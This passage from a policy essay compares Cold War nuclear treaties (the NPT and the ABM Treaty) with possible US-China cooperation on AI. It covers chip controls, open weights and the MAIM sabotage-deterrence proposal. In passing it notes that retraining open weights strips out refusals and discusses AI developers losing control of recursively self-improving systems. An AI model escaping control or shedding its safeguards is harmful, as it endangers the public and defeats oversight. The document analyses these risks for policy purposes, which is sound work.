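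The two governments therefore feared different countries. A treaty with the same ban for everyone spared them having to agree on which countries were dangerous.

### The Multilateral Force

The main obstacle to the treaty was an American plan for the Multilateral Force, a fleet of ships carrying nuclear missiles, with crews from several NATO countries and controlled by a council of those countries. Washington wanted to give West Germany a part in NATO's nuclear operations while keeping a veto over the use of the weapons. Moscow saw the plan as a way for West Germans to gain access to nuclear weapons and, before agreeing to any treaty, wanted Washington to renounce it.

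Johnson hesitated to abandon a promise to an ally. According to Cameron, both sides gave way only in the second half of 1966, after China had carried out more tests and new evidence suggested that India was moving towards a bomb. The United States quietly dropped the fleet plan. The Soviet Union stopped insisting that the United States renounce the plan publicly, and accepted a permanent West German seat on NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, where allies would discuss nuclear policy without owning any weapons.

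A second dispute concerned American bombs already in Europe, which allied crews trained to deliver in wartime. Article I of the NPT bars states with nuclear weapons from transferring them, or control over them, to anyone, and Article II bars the other members from receiving or building them. The negotiators worded both articles loosely enough for NATO's arrangement to continue. Washington held that no transfer took place while American troops guarded the bombs in peacetime, and that the treaty would no longer apply once a general war had begun. In late 1966 Moscow stopped pressing for wording that would have ruled out the arrangement.

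The Soviet Union made a real concession to get a treaty that prevented West Germany from having its own nuclear weapons. It accepted that West German pilots would train with American bombs, even though it feared West Germany more than any other potential nuclear state.

### Inspections and a promise to disarm

Article III requires members without nuclear weapons to let the IAEA check that they are not diverting nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons. Members may export such material to these countries only under the same safeguards. The superpowers left the article blank when they presented identical drafts in August 1967, because West Germany and its neighbours already had a European inspectorate and did not want a second one. The final text let countries negotiate safeguards as a group. States with nuclear weapons did not have to accept inspections.

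Safeguards rely largely on accounting. Inspectors compare a plant's records with the uranium and plutonium actually there. A chapter in Squassoni (2021), *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation*, reports that the IAEA has never concluded that anyone diverted plutonium for a bomb from a power reactor under safeguards. The treaty's worst failures, including Iraq's, involved secret programmes outside the declared plants.

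In return, countries without the bomb got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. Both were weaker than they sound. Members could still trade civilian nuclear technology with countries that had not joined, so refusing to sign did not cut a country off. Article VI obliges members only to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament, with no deadline and no requirement that the negotiations succeed. The political scientist Matthew Harries, whose work Cameron cites, thinks the wording was meant to soften the humiliation of "second-class" status. The wording also gave countries without nuclear weapons a standing right to complain at later conferences.

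### Collusion

Scholars used to explain the NPT in two ways. Some saw it as a cartel in which the nuclear powers shut everyone else out, while others saw it as a grand bargain in which most countries gave up the bomb in exchange for technology and promises. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman combined the two explanations in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015).

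Their argument starts from the fact that many countries would rather not build a bomb if their neighbours don't either. These countries will comply willingly, but only if somebody stops the few that want a bomb regardless. Only the superpowers could do that, and coercion takes a lot of resources. Suppose 30 countries were able to build a bomb and 25 would abstain as long as the rest did. The superpowers would have to coerce only five. If none would abstain voluntarily, the superpowers would have to coerce all 30, and would probably give up.

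Each superpower also needed the other's restraint. If Washington threatened a country that was building a bomb, Moscow could offer that country protection and win an ally. Neither would take on the burden of enforcement if it expected the other to take advantage. Coe and Vaynman call this collusion rather than cooperation because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted against other states' interests.

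The theory could also explain the timing. By the mid-1960s, each superpower had an ally that had recently acquired nuclear weapons and was hard to manage. France was defying American leadership in NATO, and China had broken with Moscow. Both superpowers concluded that they could lose an ally by giving it the bomb.

Coe and Vaynman support this with the negotiating record and a data set of how the superpowers reacted when countries failed to join the NPT or comply with it. They find that the two pressured reluctant countries and generally did not help countries the other was pressuring. They conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier studies had doubted.

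The historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes their account of the cause in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017). In his view, the decisive change was the Soviet Union's new ability to devastate the United States. Sharing nuclear weapons with allies had seemed an acceptable risk while America was fairly safe, but it became reckless once a war started by an ally could destroy American cities. Both superpowers then wanted to stabilise Europe, above all Germany, and they opposed proliferation partly for that reason.

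Coe and Vaynman's explanation implies that rivals in AI can collude once both think that the technology's spread hurts them, while Nuti's implies that they may first have to accept that neither can escape the other's power. The evidence about Germany favours Nuti on Soviet motives, but he does not deny that the superpowers colluded once they had agreed on Article I.

It is harder to say how much proliferation they prevented. Nine countries have the bomb today, and Kennedy warned in 1963 that as many as 25 more might get it within a decade. Comparing those numbers exaggerates the treaty's effect, because earlier that year his Defense Department had predicted a total of only 12 nuclear powers, according to the introduction to Squassoni's collection. The department's estimate was lower partly because it thought cost and lack of military need would deter many countries.

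### South Africa and the limits of enforcement

The best-documented case of joint enforcement took place in 1977. On 6 August the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. A Soviet satellite had passed over the site in early July. Sarah Bidgood, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, notes that the United States had its own pictures from 4 July, though Moscow usually gets credit for the discovery. It is not clear when American analysts first studied the pictures.

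Both governments then worked to stop the test. On 23 August President Jimmy Carter announced that South Africa had denied any intention of developing nuclear explosives, and no test took place. Bidgood thinks Moscow probably risked exposing a spy in South Africa by sharing what it knew. Relations were poor at the time. The superpowers backed opposite sides in a conflict in the Horn of Africa, and their nuclear talks had stalled. The Soviet press was accusing the West of helping South Africa get the bomb while Soviet diplomats worked privately with the Americans.

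The joint pressure stopped a test, but South Africa continued its programme and built six nuclear weapons, which it later dismantled.

The superpowers also cooperated on controlling nuclear exports. India had used a Canadian reactor and American heavy water, both supplied for peaceful purposes, to develop the nuclear device it exploded in 1974. In response, the main exporters met in London to agree on stricter rules, and the Soviet Union sided with the United States more often than France, West Germany or Japan did. American and Soviet officials also held high-level talks on proliferation every six months during much of the Carter and Reagan presidencies, even after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979.

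But each superpower made exceptions for its friends. Moscow did not criticise India's 1974 nuclear test. West Germany had signed the NPT by then, and a nuclear India could help to balance China. After the invasion of Afghanistan, Washington needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces and played down its objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme. Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said the United States would "set that aside for the time being". The superpowers cooperated on non-proliferation despite their ideological hostility, but they often gave it lower priority when they had a more urgent need for a country's help.

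### Resentment and security

Many governments resented the arrangement. India, Pakistan, Israel, Brazil and South Africa refused to sign. France and China, which the treaty recognised as nuclear powers, stayed out until 1992. Allies in both halves of Europe worried that the two superpowers would jointly rule everyone else. Sarkar, a reviewer in another H-Diplo/ISSF forum, asked whether there was also a divide between North and South, since Chinese and Indian tests alarmed American officials in a way that British and French tests had not.

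The complaint was fair, because the NPT allows five countries to have weapons that it denies to everyone else, and those five have not disarmed. Yet most countries joined, and American pressure cannot explain all of their decisions. A country that gives up the bomb is safer if its neighbours do the same and inspectors check on them. Harries argues that a decisive number of governments valued this security more than a firm commitment to disarmament. O'Mahoney points out that several important countries ratified the treaty within two years of India's test, even though the test had cast doubt on the whole treaty. If they had seen the NPT only as a burden imposed by the superpowers, the test would have given them a good excuse to stay out.

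The bargain is now under strain. In May 2026, after four weeks of talks, the treaty's latest review conference ended without an agreed document, for the third time in a row. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called the outcome "disastrous for this regime". According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, an important reason was a sentence in the draft saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Diplomats said the American delegation insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA safeguards.

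Russia and the United States, the old partners in enforcement, disagreed about who was at fault. In an interview with the newspaper Kommersant (Chernenko, 2026), the head of the Russian delegation, Andrei Belousov, pointed to American and Israeli actions. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes more narrowly that such conferences should not focus on regional quarrels, which also caused the failures of 2015 and 2022. Delegates still expressed general support for the treaty, but the Belfer Center's task force found that nuclear cooperation between Washington and Moscow had almost completely stopped.

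### Whom the United States and China might want to stop

The shared interest most like the one behind the NPT is keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and criminals. Bessent named them among the common threats he wanted to discuss with China. A group that used AI to design a pathogen could start an epidemic that reached both countries, and criminals could use AI to attack banks or hospitals in either. During the Cold War, each superpower excused proliferation by governments it needed. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to need a terrorist group in the same way, although governments sometimes tolerate hackers who attack their rivals.

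It is less clear that the two countries want to keep advanced AI from smaller states, because they compete to supply it. In the press release for its November 2026 chip rule, the US government said it was committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology". Chinese companies want foreign customers too. In this respect the rivalry is more like that of the 1950s, when each superpower expected to gain from helping its friends, than that of the late 1960s. Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that this could change if countries used the AI they had bought against their suppliers.

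Smaller states would also have more to lose from restrictions on AI than from restrictions on nuclear weapons. A country can have nuclear power without nuclear weapons, and inspectors can check that it is not using its power programme to make them. But the same AI model may help a chemist to develop a drug and a terrorist to make a poison. An agreement that kept the best models from most countries would deny them medical and economic benefits, so they would have a stronger case against joint American and Chinese control than India had against the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

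### Copies and open weights

Controlling nuclear material works partly because a bomb uses it up. Ten bombs take roughly ten times as much plutonium or enriched uranium as one, and producing it requires large plants and usually years. By contrast, anyone with an AI model's weights can copy them in hours, and running a copy takes far less computing power than training did.

A single failure to prevent theft therefore matters much more with AI than with nuclear weapons. When Pakistan obtained stolen enrichment technology from the Netherlands in the 1970s, it still had to build the plants and enrich the uranium. If somebody steals the weights of a dangerous model and posts them online, every group with enough chips to run the model can use it, and no government can get it back.

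The developers of many of the best models, including the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, publish the weights for anyone to download, so nobody has to steal them. Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can retrain the model to comply. The developer also cannot see how people use downloaded copies, or cut off a user who is planning an attack.

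Companies outside China have also released open weights, including Meta in the United States and Mistral in France. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, introduced a control on the export of model weights. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) applied the control only to certain closed models. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the framework, and removed the control on weights in November 2026.

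Open weights also let researchers study the models and let poorer countries use them without depending on a foreign company. Hugging Face relied on an open model to investigate the July break-in. A general ban on open weights would probably fail, because China's laboratories would lose one of their main ways to attract users while American companies kept selling access to closed models.

A narrower agreement would be easier to defend. Both governments could require their laboratories to test models before release, and to withhold the weights of any model that gave substantial help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. Each would enforce the rule on its own companies, which is simpler than coercing foreign governments. But the agreement would not bind capable developers in other countries, such as Mistral. A single laboratory could defeat its purpose by publishing a dangerous model,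 whereas the superpowers could tolerate a few nuclear states outside the NPT.

### Chip controls

Chips are easier to restrict than copies of a model. The United States already restricts chip exports, but mainly to China, whose help it would need to stop others.

The controls began in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives their purpose as restricting exports that would advance China's "military modernization and surveillance efforts". The bureau has since both tightened and loosened them. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that it would refuse licences to sell certain chips to China with a review of each application.

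Chinese companies that could not import American chips had been able to use them remotely by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. Under a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. One Nvidia H100, introduced in 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. The largest AI data centres have hundreds of thousands of chips.

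The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because American officials fear that buyers there will pass them on to China. Many American-owned companies in those countries are exempt.

The security case for the controls is serious. China's armed forces could use advanced AI to plan operations or find weaknesses in American computer networks, and a government cannot easily separate military from civilian computing once the chips are installed. Restrictions on shipping chips achieve little if the companies denied them can rent them in a neighboring country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) made this argument for the November rule. The controls might also help limit the spread of dangerous models, since Chinese laboratories with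 fewer chips would have less powerful models to give away. If McGuire is right that rivals sign treaties when they are equal or when one has given up hope of winning, controls that convinced Beijing it could not catch up might eventually make an agreement easier.

Chip restrictions also strain relations with China. China's foreign ministry called the November rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Its commerce ministry said that the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures, as reported in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The timing made matters worse, because a meeting between Trump and Xi was only days away, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip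 curbs*. Bessent was leading talks with China on common threats while his own department, the US Treasury, was drafting the new restrictions with the National Security Council.

The Chinese objection is partly a negotiating position, and the presidents met and discussed AI anyway. But Beijing has reason to be suspicious of American proposals to stop dangerous AI from spreading. Morrison Foerster describes the US chip controls as an effort to limit Chinese companies' computing power for civilian as well as military AI. A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether a joint system for tracking chips, supposedly aimed at terrorists, would end up helping Washington enforce those controls against China.

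The Cold War shows that export controls do not rule out cooperation. From 1949 the United States and its allies ran a committee called CoCom, which restricted sales of computers and other advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. It was still operating when the superpowers signed each of the three treaties and when they worked together on South Africa.

The CoCom embargo, however, did not threaten the Soviet Union's position as a nuclear power. By the time of the NPT, Moscow already had a large arsenal, and the treaty formally recognised it as one of five states entitled to nuclear weapons. Because both superpowers' status was secure, they could cooperate to stop other states from acquiring these weapons. Washington, by contrast, is still trying to limit China's progress in AI, so Beijing has less reason to help protect a lead that it has not been allowed to share.

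## Mutual vulnerability and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

By the late 1960s the Soviet Union's place as a nuclear power was secure because the superpowers had become mutually vulnerable. They agreed to remain so in the ABM Treaty of 1972 by giving up nationwide missile defences. Some AI strategists want to adapt the idea behind the treaty because they expect advanced AI to give one country a chance to escape retaliation.

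### How a shield can look like a threat

Suppose two rivals have 2,000 nuclear warheads each, and one of them builds 1,000 interceptor missiles, each with a 70 per cent chance of destroying its target. If the other country launches all 2,000 warheads in a surprise attack, the shield hardly helps. The interceptors can engage only half of the warheads and will miss about 300 of those, so about 1,300 get through.

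The shield works far better if its owner attacks first. Suppose the victim has 200 warheads left after the attack and fires them all back. The attacker can now aim five interceptors at each one. A warhead gets through only if all five miss, which has a probability of 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. An average of about 0.5 of the 200 warheads would arrive, with roughly a 61 per cent chance that none would, so the threat of retaliation may no longer deter an attack.

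A government may build a missile shield only to protect its people. But its rival sees a system that could do little against a full surprise attack, yet could stop much of the weakened retaliation if the shield's owner struck first. In a crisis, the rival would have a reason to launch early, before it lost most of its weapons.

In calmer times, the country facing the shield would build more warheads. If it fitted three to every missile, the same attack would leave it with 600 warheads instead of 200. The 1,000 interceptors could then engage 400 of them twice and 200 once, and about 96 would get through. The shield's owner would want more interceptors, and the arms race would continue. Real interceptors would probably do worse, since decoys or a blinded radar can make them all fail together. But a government whose survival depends on retaliation can't count on its rival's interceptors failing.

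### From Glassboro to Moscow

President Johnson raised the problem of missile defence with the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. The Soviet Union was building a defence around Moscow, and Johnson was under pressure to build an American one. He was already paying for the Vietnam War and an expensive domestic programme. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) explains that he also feared conservatives would punish him if he held back alone, so he wanted the Soviet Union to do the same.

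Over lunch on 23 June, McNamara tried to persuade Kosygin to limit both defensive and offensive weapons. According to the official American summary, Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, Kosygin thought the Americans wanted to restrict only defences, and replied that offensive weapons did much more to cause tension. He also said he was shocked by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones. McNamara meant that building a defence was futile because an attacker could overwhelm it for less than it had cost, but Kosygin took this for a "commercial approach" to the problem.

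In August 1967, a Soviet official told an American that the setting for McNamara's remarks had been a mistake, according to a document from the National Security Archive. The official thought the large audience had inhibited McNamara, and the American added that lunch had broken up before McNamara finished. The official also indicated that his government had debated the question at length, and that opponents in the Soviet military could raise technical points that diplomats could not answer.

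Kosygin wanted to deal with Vietnam and the Middle East before arms control. By the time Moscow agreed to talks, Johnson was about to leave office.

Richard Nixon had promised voters to restore American superiority. In March 1969 his administration proposed Safeguard, a missile defence with 12 sites. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics and computing would eventually produce a far better defence than the Soviet Union could build.

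Kissinger had another reason for wanting missile defences. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) describes a May 1969 memorandum in which he advised Nixon that a ban on them was "probably not in our interest". He argued that a ban would make Soviet retaliation against an American first strike more destructive, and that a president who expected such retaliation might lose his resolve in a crisis. At least one of Nixon's advisers therefore wanted missile defences partly because they could make Washington bolder, as Soviet planners feared.

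Congress was much less keen on Safeguard. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over money for the first phase, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in favour of funding it. Critics thought the system was expensive and technically doubtful. According to the National Security Archive, they also feared that both countries would build more warheads to get through each other's defences. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not pay for all 12 sites any time soon. If the United States could not build a large system, they wanted to stop the Soviet Union from building one, so they began to support an agreement that would strictly limit both sides.

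In April 1970 the American negotiators offered several options, including one that would let each country defend only its capital. The Soviet delegation showed interest in it that same month. Burr suspects that Nixon and Kissinger had expected a refusal, which would have helped them persuade Congress to approve more missile defence sites. Instead, their officials worried that senators would learn that the Soviets were willing to accept such limited defences.

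In March 1971 the Americans tried to improve their terms by proposing that they have four sites to defend their missiles and the Soviets have one to defend Moscow. The Soviet delegation dismissed the idea. Kissinger privately admitted that he had "no military rationale" for the American sites. His staff had estimated that, against the worst threat they could foresee for 1979, four sites would save only about ten more missiles than no defence.

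By then Moscow wanted the talks to concentrate on limiting missile defences, while Washington also wanted to stop the rapid growth of the Soviet missile force. Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, secretly worked out a compromise, which Nixon made public on 20 May 1971 in his *Remarks Announcing an Agreement on Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*. The two governments would concentrate that year on limiting missile defences and, at the same time, agree on "certain measures" to limit offensive weapons. The negotiators needed another year to finish both agreements.

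### Two sites, then one

Article III of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* allowed each country two defended areas, one around its capital and the other around a field of missile silos. Each area could have a radius of 150 kilometres and contain at most 100 interceptors. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that the areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart, which kept them from merging into a wider shield. The treaty also banned both countries from developing, testing or deploying missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.

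Even if 200 interceptors could protect the entire country, about 60 of the 200 surviving warheads in the example above would get through. Neither government built its second site. Congress did not want to pay for one around Washington, and the Soviet Union had little interest in defending missile silos. In 1974 a protocol reduced the allowance to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow, and the United States kept its site at a missile field near Grand Forks, North Dakota, until Congress closed it.

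Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement on offensive weapons on the same day as the treaty. It limited launchers, meaning silos on land and missile tubes on submarines, which satellites could count. The agreement was to last five years, according to the State Department's report to Nixon (1972).

| Limit under the Interim Agreement | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles, existing or under construction | 1,054 | About 1,618 |
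| Submarine launchers, without giving up older launchers | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launchers, if older launchers are dismantled in exchange | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

The Soviet Union could keep more launchers, but the agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile carried. The United States was fitting its missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target, and the State Department's report confirmed that these conversions could continue. According to Cameron, the administration expected to have about 3,200 such warheads when the agreement expired in 1977.

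Like missile defences, multiple warheads made a first strike more tempting. If an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying a silo, 100 missiles with one warhead each can threaten only 50 silos. With three warheads each, the same 100 missiles can threaten 150, so the attacker can destroy more missiles than it uses.

### Stability or advantage

Supporters of the treaty usually explain it in terms of mutual vulnerability. Kissinger told members of Congress in June 1972 that limits on defences would reduce the incentive to keep deploying offensive weapons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) credits the treaty with helping make later cuts in both arsenals possible.

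If stability had been the main aim, though, the superpowers should also have limited multiple warheads. Schelling, whose ideas the treaty seemed to embody, complained in 1985 that arms control had gone wrong by neglecting such technical improvements. Cameron attributes the omission to politics. Moscow was most worried about advanced American defences. The Vietnam War had turned Congress against new weapons programmes, and Nixon needed a diplomatic success. He privately doubted the deal but could not get a better one, and he then used the language of stability to defend it in public.

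Maurer sees the treaty as a bargain between two groups of American officials. Gerard Smith, who led the negotiations, thought missile defence was inherently dangerous and wanted a permanent ban. Laird and Packard thought the United States would win a race in missile defence once the technology improved and Congress changed its mind. The treaty gave Smith strict limits at once, while the Pentagon got a site to learn from, the freedom to do research, and a right to withdraw. The Soviet delegates had considered the right to withdraw unnecessary.

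The documents support Maurer and Cameron on what Nixon's government wanted. Kissinger's argument to Congress in 1972 was close to the opposite of his advice to Nixon in 1969, and in between he kept pressing for more American sites than Soviet ones. But the stability argument still mattered, because it helped turn senators against Safeguard. Without their opposition, the administration would have had much less reason to settle for so little.

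The treaty also outlasted the bargain over offensive weapons. In May 1972 Smith's delegation formally warned that the United States might have grounds to withdraw if the two sides did not agree on fuller offensive limits within five years. They missed that deadline, but the United States stayed in the treaty.

Both countries were already vulnerable before they signed the treaty. The CIA reported in August 1970 that the Soviet Union had cut back its plans for defending Moscow, probably because it recognised that a determined attack could overwhelm or exhaust the system. Each government gave up a nationwide defence that would not yet have worked against the other. The treaty is therefore weak evidence that enemies will renounce a decisive advantage, because neither country was close to having one.

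### Krasnoyarsk and the American withdrawal

The Soviet Union clearly violated the treaty at least once. A nationwide defence needs large radars to track incoming warheads, and these take years to build. Article VI therefore allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. Moscow said the radar would track objects in space, which the treaty permitted. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty, and his government agreed to dismantle it.

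The Krasnoyarsk radar supports the charge that the Soviet Union cheated on nuclear agreements, but it does not show that the treaty restrained only the United States. The radar was probably meant for early warning, and Soviet planners seem to have chosen the site mainly because building further north would have cost more. It could not have protected the country without many more interceptors than the 100 the treaty allowed around Moscow. The United States also found the radar before the Soviet Union finished it, although the Soviets took six years to admit the violation.

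The United States also tested the treaty's limits. In the 1980s the Reagan administration reinterpreted it to permit work on space-based defences for its Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shield the country from missiles. Burr notes that participants in the original negotiations sharply criticised the new reading, and the Clinton administration later dropped it.

By the time the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, the Soviet Union no longer existed and American officials worried more about future missiles from North Korea and Iraq. Many of the treaty's supporters thought President Bush had betrayed it. Maurer suggests that withdrawal was in some ways its "natural culmination", since the treaty had held back Soviet and then Russian defences until the United States was ready to build its own. This phrase makes the outcome sound more planned than it was, because nobody in 1972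 could have known the wait would last 30 years or the Soviet Union would collapse. But his account does show that a government may accept a limit on a technology to gain time.

Russia's reaction was largely consistent with the stability argument. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented new nuclear weapons designed to get past American defences and described them as a response to the US withdrawal from the treaty, though Russia might have wanted some of them anyway.

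### Two kinds of vulnerability to AI

Advanced AI could endanger a country if a rival built a very powerful system, kept control of it and used it to dominate others, or if a developer, at home or abroad, lost control of such a system. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* points out that a state could undermine its rivals' security by keeping control, and everyone's security, including its own, by losing it.

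A rival's AI poses a danger similar to the one that worried supporters of the ABM Treaty. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) think that superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, might help a state invent "superweapons" such as advanced missile defences. If they are right, AI could end the mutual vulnerability that has protected the nuclear powers from one another.

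Leaders have a selfish reason to be careful not to lose control of their own country's AI, because the country could suffer even if its rival did nothing. A country that starts a nuclear war, by contrast, suffers because its victim retaliates.

Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that some nuclear agreements rested partly on an acceptance of parity and mutual vulnerability, and that a race for a lasting monopoly may give countries no similar reason for restraint. In such a race, the hope of winning may outweigh caution. The leading country would have little reason to accept limits, though the country behind might welcome them. Daley thinks mutual monitoring is most plausible when neither side can be certain that a temporary lead will last.

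Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, expected the United States to win a race to build missile defences, yet it accepted limits because Congress controlled the money and was reluctant to spend it. American AI companies get much of their money from private investors and customers, so Congress would have to pass a law to hold them back. It could not simply decline to pay, as it did with the Safeguard missile defence system.

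### A race in numbers

A game with invented numbers shows how the two dangers interact. Two states each decide whether to race for the most powerful AI or to hold back. The winner of the race gets 10 and the loser gets −10. If both hold back, each gets 0. If either races, there is some chance of a catastrophe, such as loss of control, in which case nobody wins and each gets −90.

Suppose the rival holds back. With a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, racing is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5 on average, which is better than the 0 from holding back. With a 20 per cent chance, racing is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10, so holding back is better. The two choices are equally good at 10 per cent.

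Now suppose the rival races. If the state races too and has an even chance of winning, its possible gains and losses cancel out, leaving only the risk of catastrophe. If it holds back, it loses the race and remains exposed to a catastrophe that starts in the other country. The table shows the average result for one state, assuming a second racer does not increase the risk of catastrophe.

| What the two states do | 5% chance of catastrophe | 20% chance of catastrophe |
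|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| The state races and its rival holds back | +5 | −10 |
| Both race | −4.5 | −18 |
| The state holds back and its rival races | −14 | −26 |

At 5 per cent, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get −4.5, although both would do better if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back is unreliable because each state would gain 5 by breaking it. An agreement therefore has to be enforced with a penalty large enough to cancel that gain.

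At 20 per cent, neither state wants to race against a rival that holds back. But if its rival races, a state still does better by racing too, since it gets −18 rather than −26. Two frightened states may therefore race only because each expects the other to. They need assurance, meaning good evidence that the other is holding back. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 44 per cent likely to do the same.

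The result changes if the two states disagree about the risk, because one confident state is enough to make both race. If one puts the risk at 5 per cent and the other at 20, the first will race whatever the second does, and the second will race in response.

States will also accept more danger for a bigger prize. If winning were worth 90 instead of 10, a state would gain by racing against a restrained rival as long as the chance of catastrophe was below 50 per cent. This illustrates Daley's objection, because lasting dominance would be a far bigger prize than a temporary lead.

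However, a second racer might make the race more dangerous, for example if competition led both sides to skip safety tests. If a second racer raised the chance of catastrophe from 20 per cent to more than about 29 per cent, a state would do better to hold back even if its rival was racing.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a form of enforcement that could begin working without a treaty. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War term for deterrence between mutually vulnerable powers. Under MAIM, states would threaten to sabotage any rival project that seemed likely to give its owner dominance through AI. They could start with cyberattacks and, if those failed, escalate as far as physical attacks on data centres.

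Hendrycks and Khoja's main example of a trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. A state that started one might leave its rivals far behind or lose control of the result. Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is feasible because the data centres that train frontier AI are so large and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground, and because most laboratories have poor security. They also want governments to discuss in advance what would provoke an attack, and to let each other verify their activities.

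One proposal for deterring rival AI projects through the threat of sabotage advises states not to protect their own projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. This applies the idea behind the ABM Treaty to data centres, since each country would leave something valuable exposed to reassure the other. But the superpowers' cities were exposed to retaliation, which would come only after a nuclear attack. Saboteurs would have to act before the rival succeeded, perhaps on poor evidence, and a government that waited too long could lose its chance. Supporters of the ABM Treaty hoped to remove this kind of pressure to strike early.

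*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, argues that AI deterrence differs from nuclear deterrence. As Hendrycks and Khoja summarise the argument, a victim may not know who attacked it, and retaliation is less reliable. Wildeford and Delaney also question whether either country could gain a decisive lead when the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM works by disabling the AI project, whoever carries out the attack, and does not depend on retaliation. They add that fully automated research could quickly turn a lead of months into a decisive one.

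Other critics doubt that states could see enough of a rival's AI progress to judge correctly whether to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a government might miss a real advance, or mistake normal activity for a threat and attack needlessly. David Abecassis argues that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the research institute MIRI, compares the scheme with an earlier proposal for a moratorium backed by airstrikes, which assumed that outsiders could detect dangerous progress and stop it in time.

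Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have recursive AI self-improvement taking months or years, and that any race to superintelligence would risk mistaken attacks. The second reply is partly right, since governments will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. But MAIM would reduce the danger only if threats and agreed warnings prevented more attacks than they encouraged, and no rivals have tested that yet.

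Iskander Rehman of the research organisation RAND and his colleagues raise a different problem. They argue that a state loses its AI project whether it halts the project or suffers sabotage, so it might as well race. Their argument holds in the game if the racer loses nothing more through sabotage. With a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, racing is worth 5 if there is no sabotage. If sabotage succeeds four times in five and returns the racer to 0, racing is still worth a fifth of that 5, or 1, which is better than holding back. To deter the racer, successful sabotage would also have to inflict a further loss of more than 1.25, for example by wrecking equipment.

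Hendrycks and Khoja reply that racing would put a state at a disadvantage even without a successful attack. The state would have to spend heavily on protection, and by ignoring repeated warnings it would give other states grounds for stronger measures. These disadvantages are real, but they might seem small to a government that expected to win lasting dominance.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme by force. Iran, however, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. If the United States or China bombed one of the other's data centres, the victim could threaten nuclear retaliation. Mutual vulnerability would therefore make it hard to credibly threaten the most forceful kinds of sabotage, so the two countries would have to rely mainly on cyberattacks and other covert methods.

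### What American and Chinese leaders say they believe

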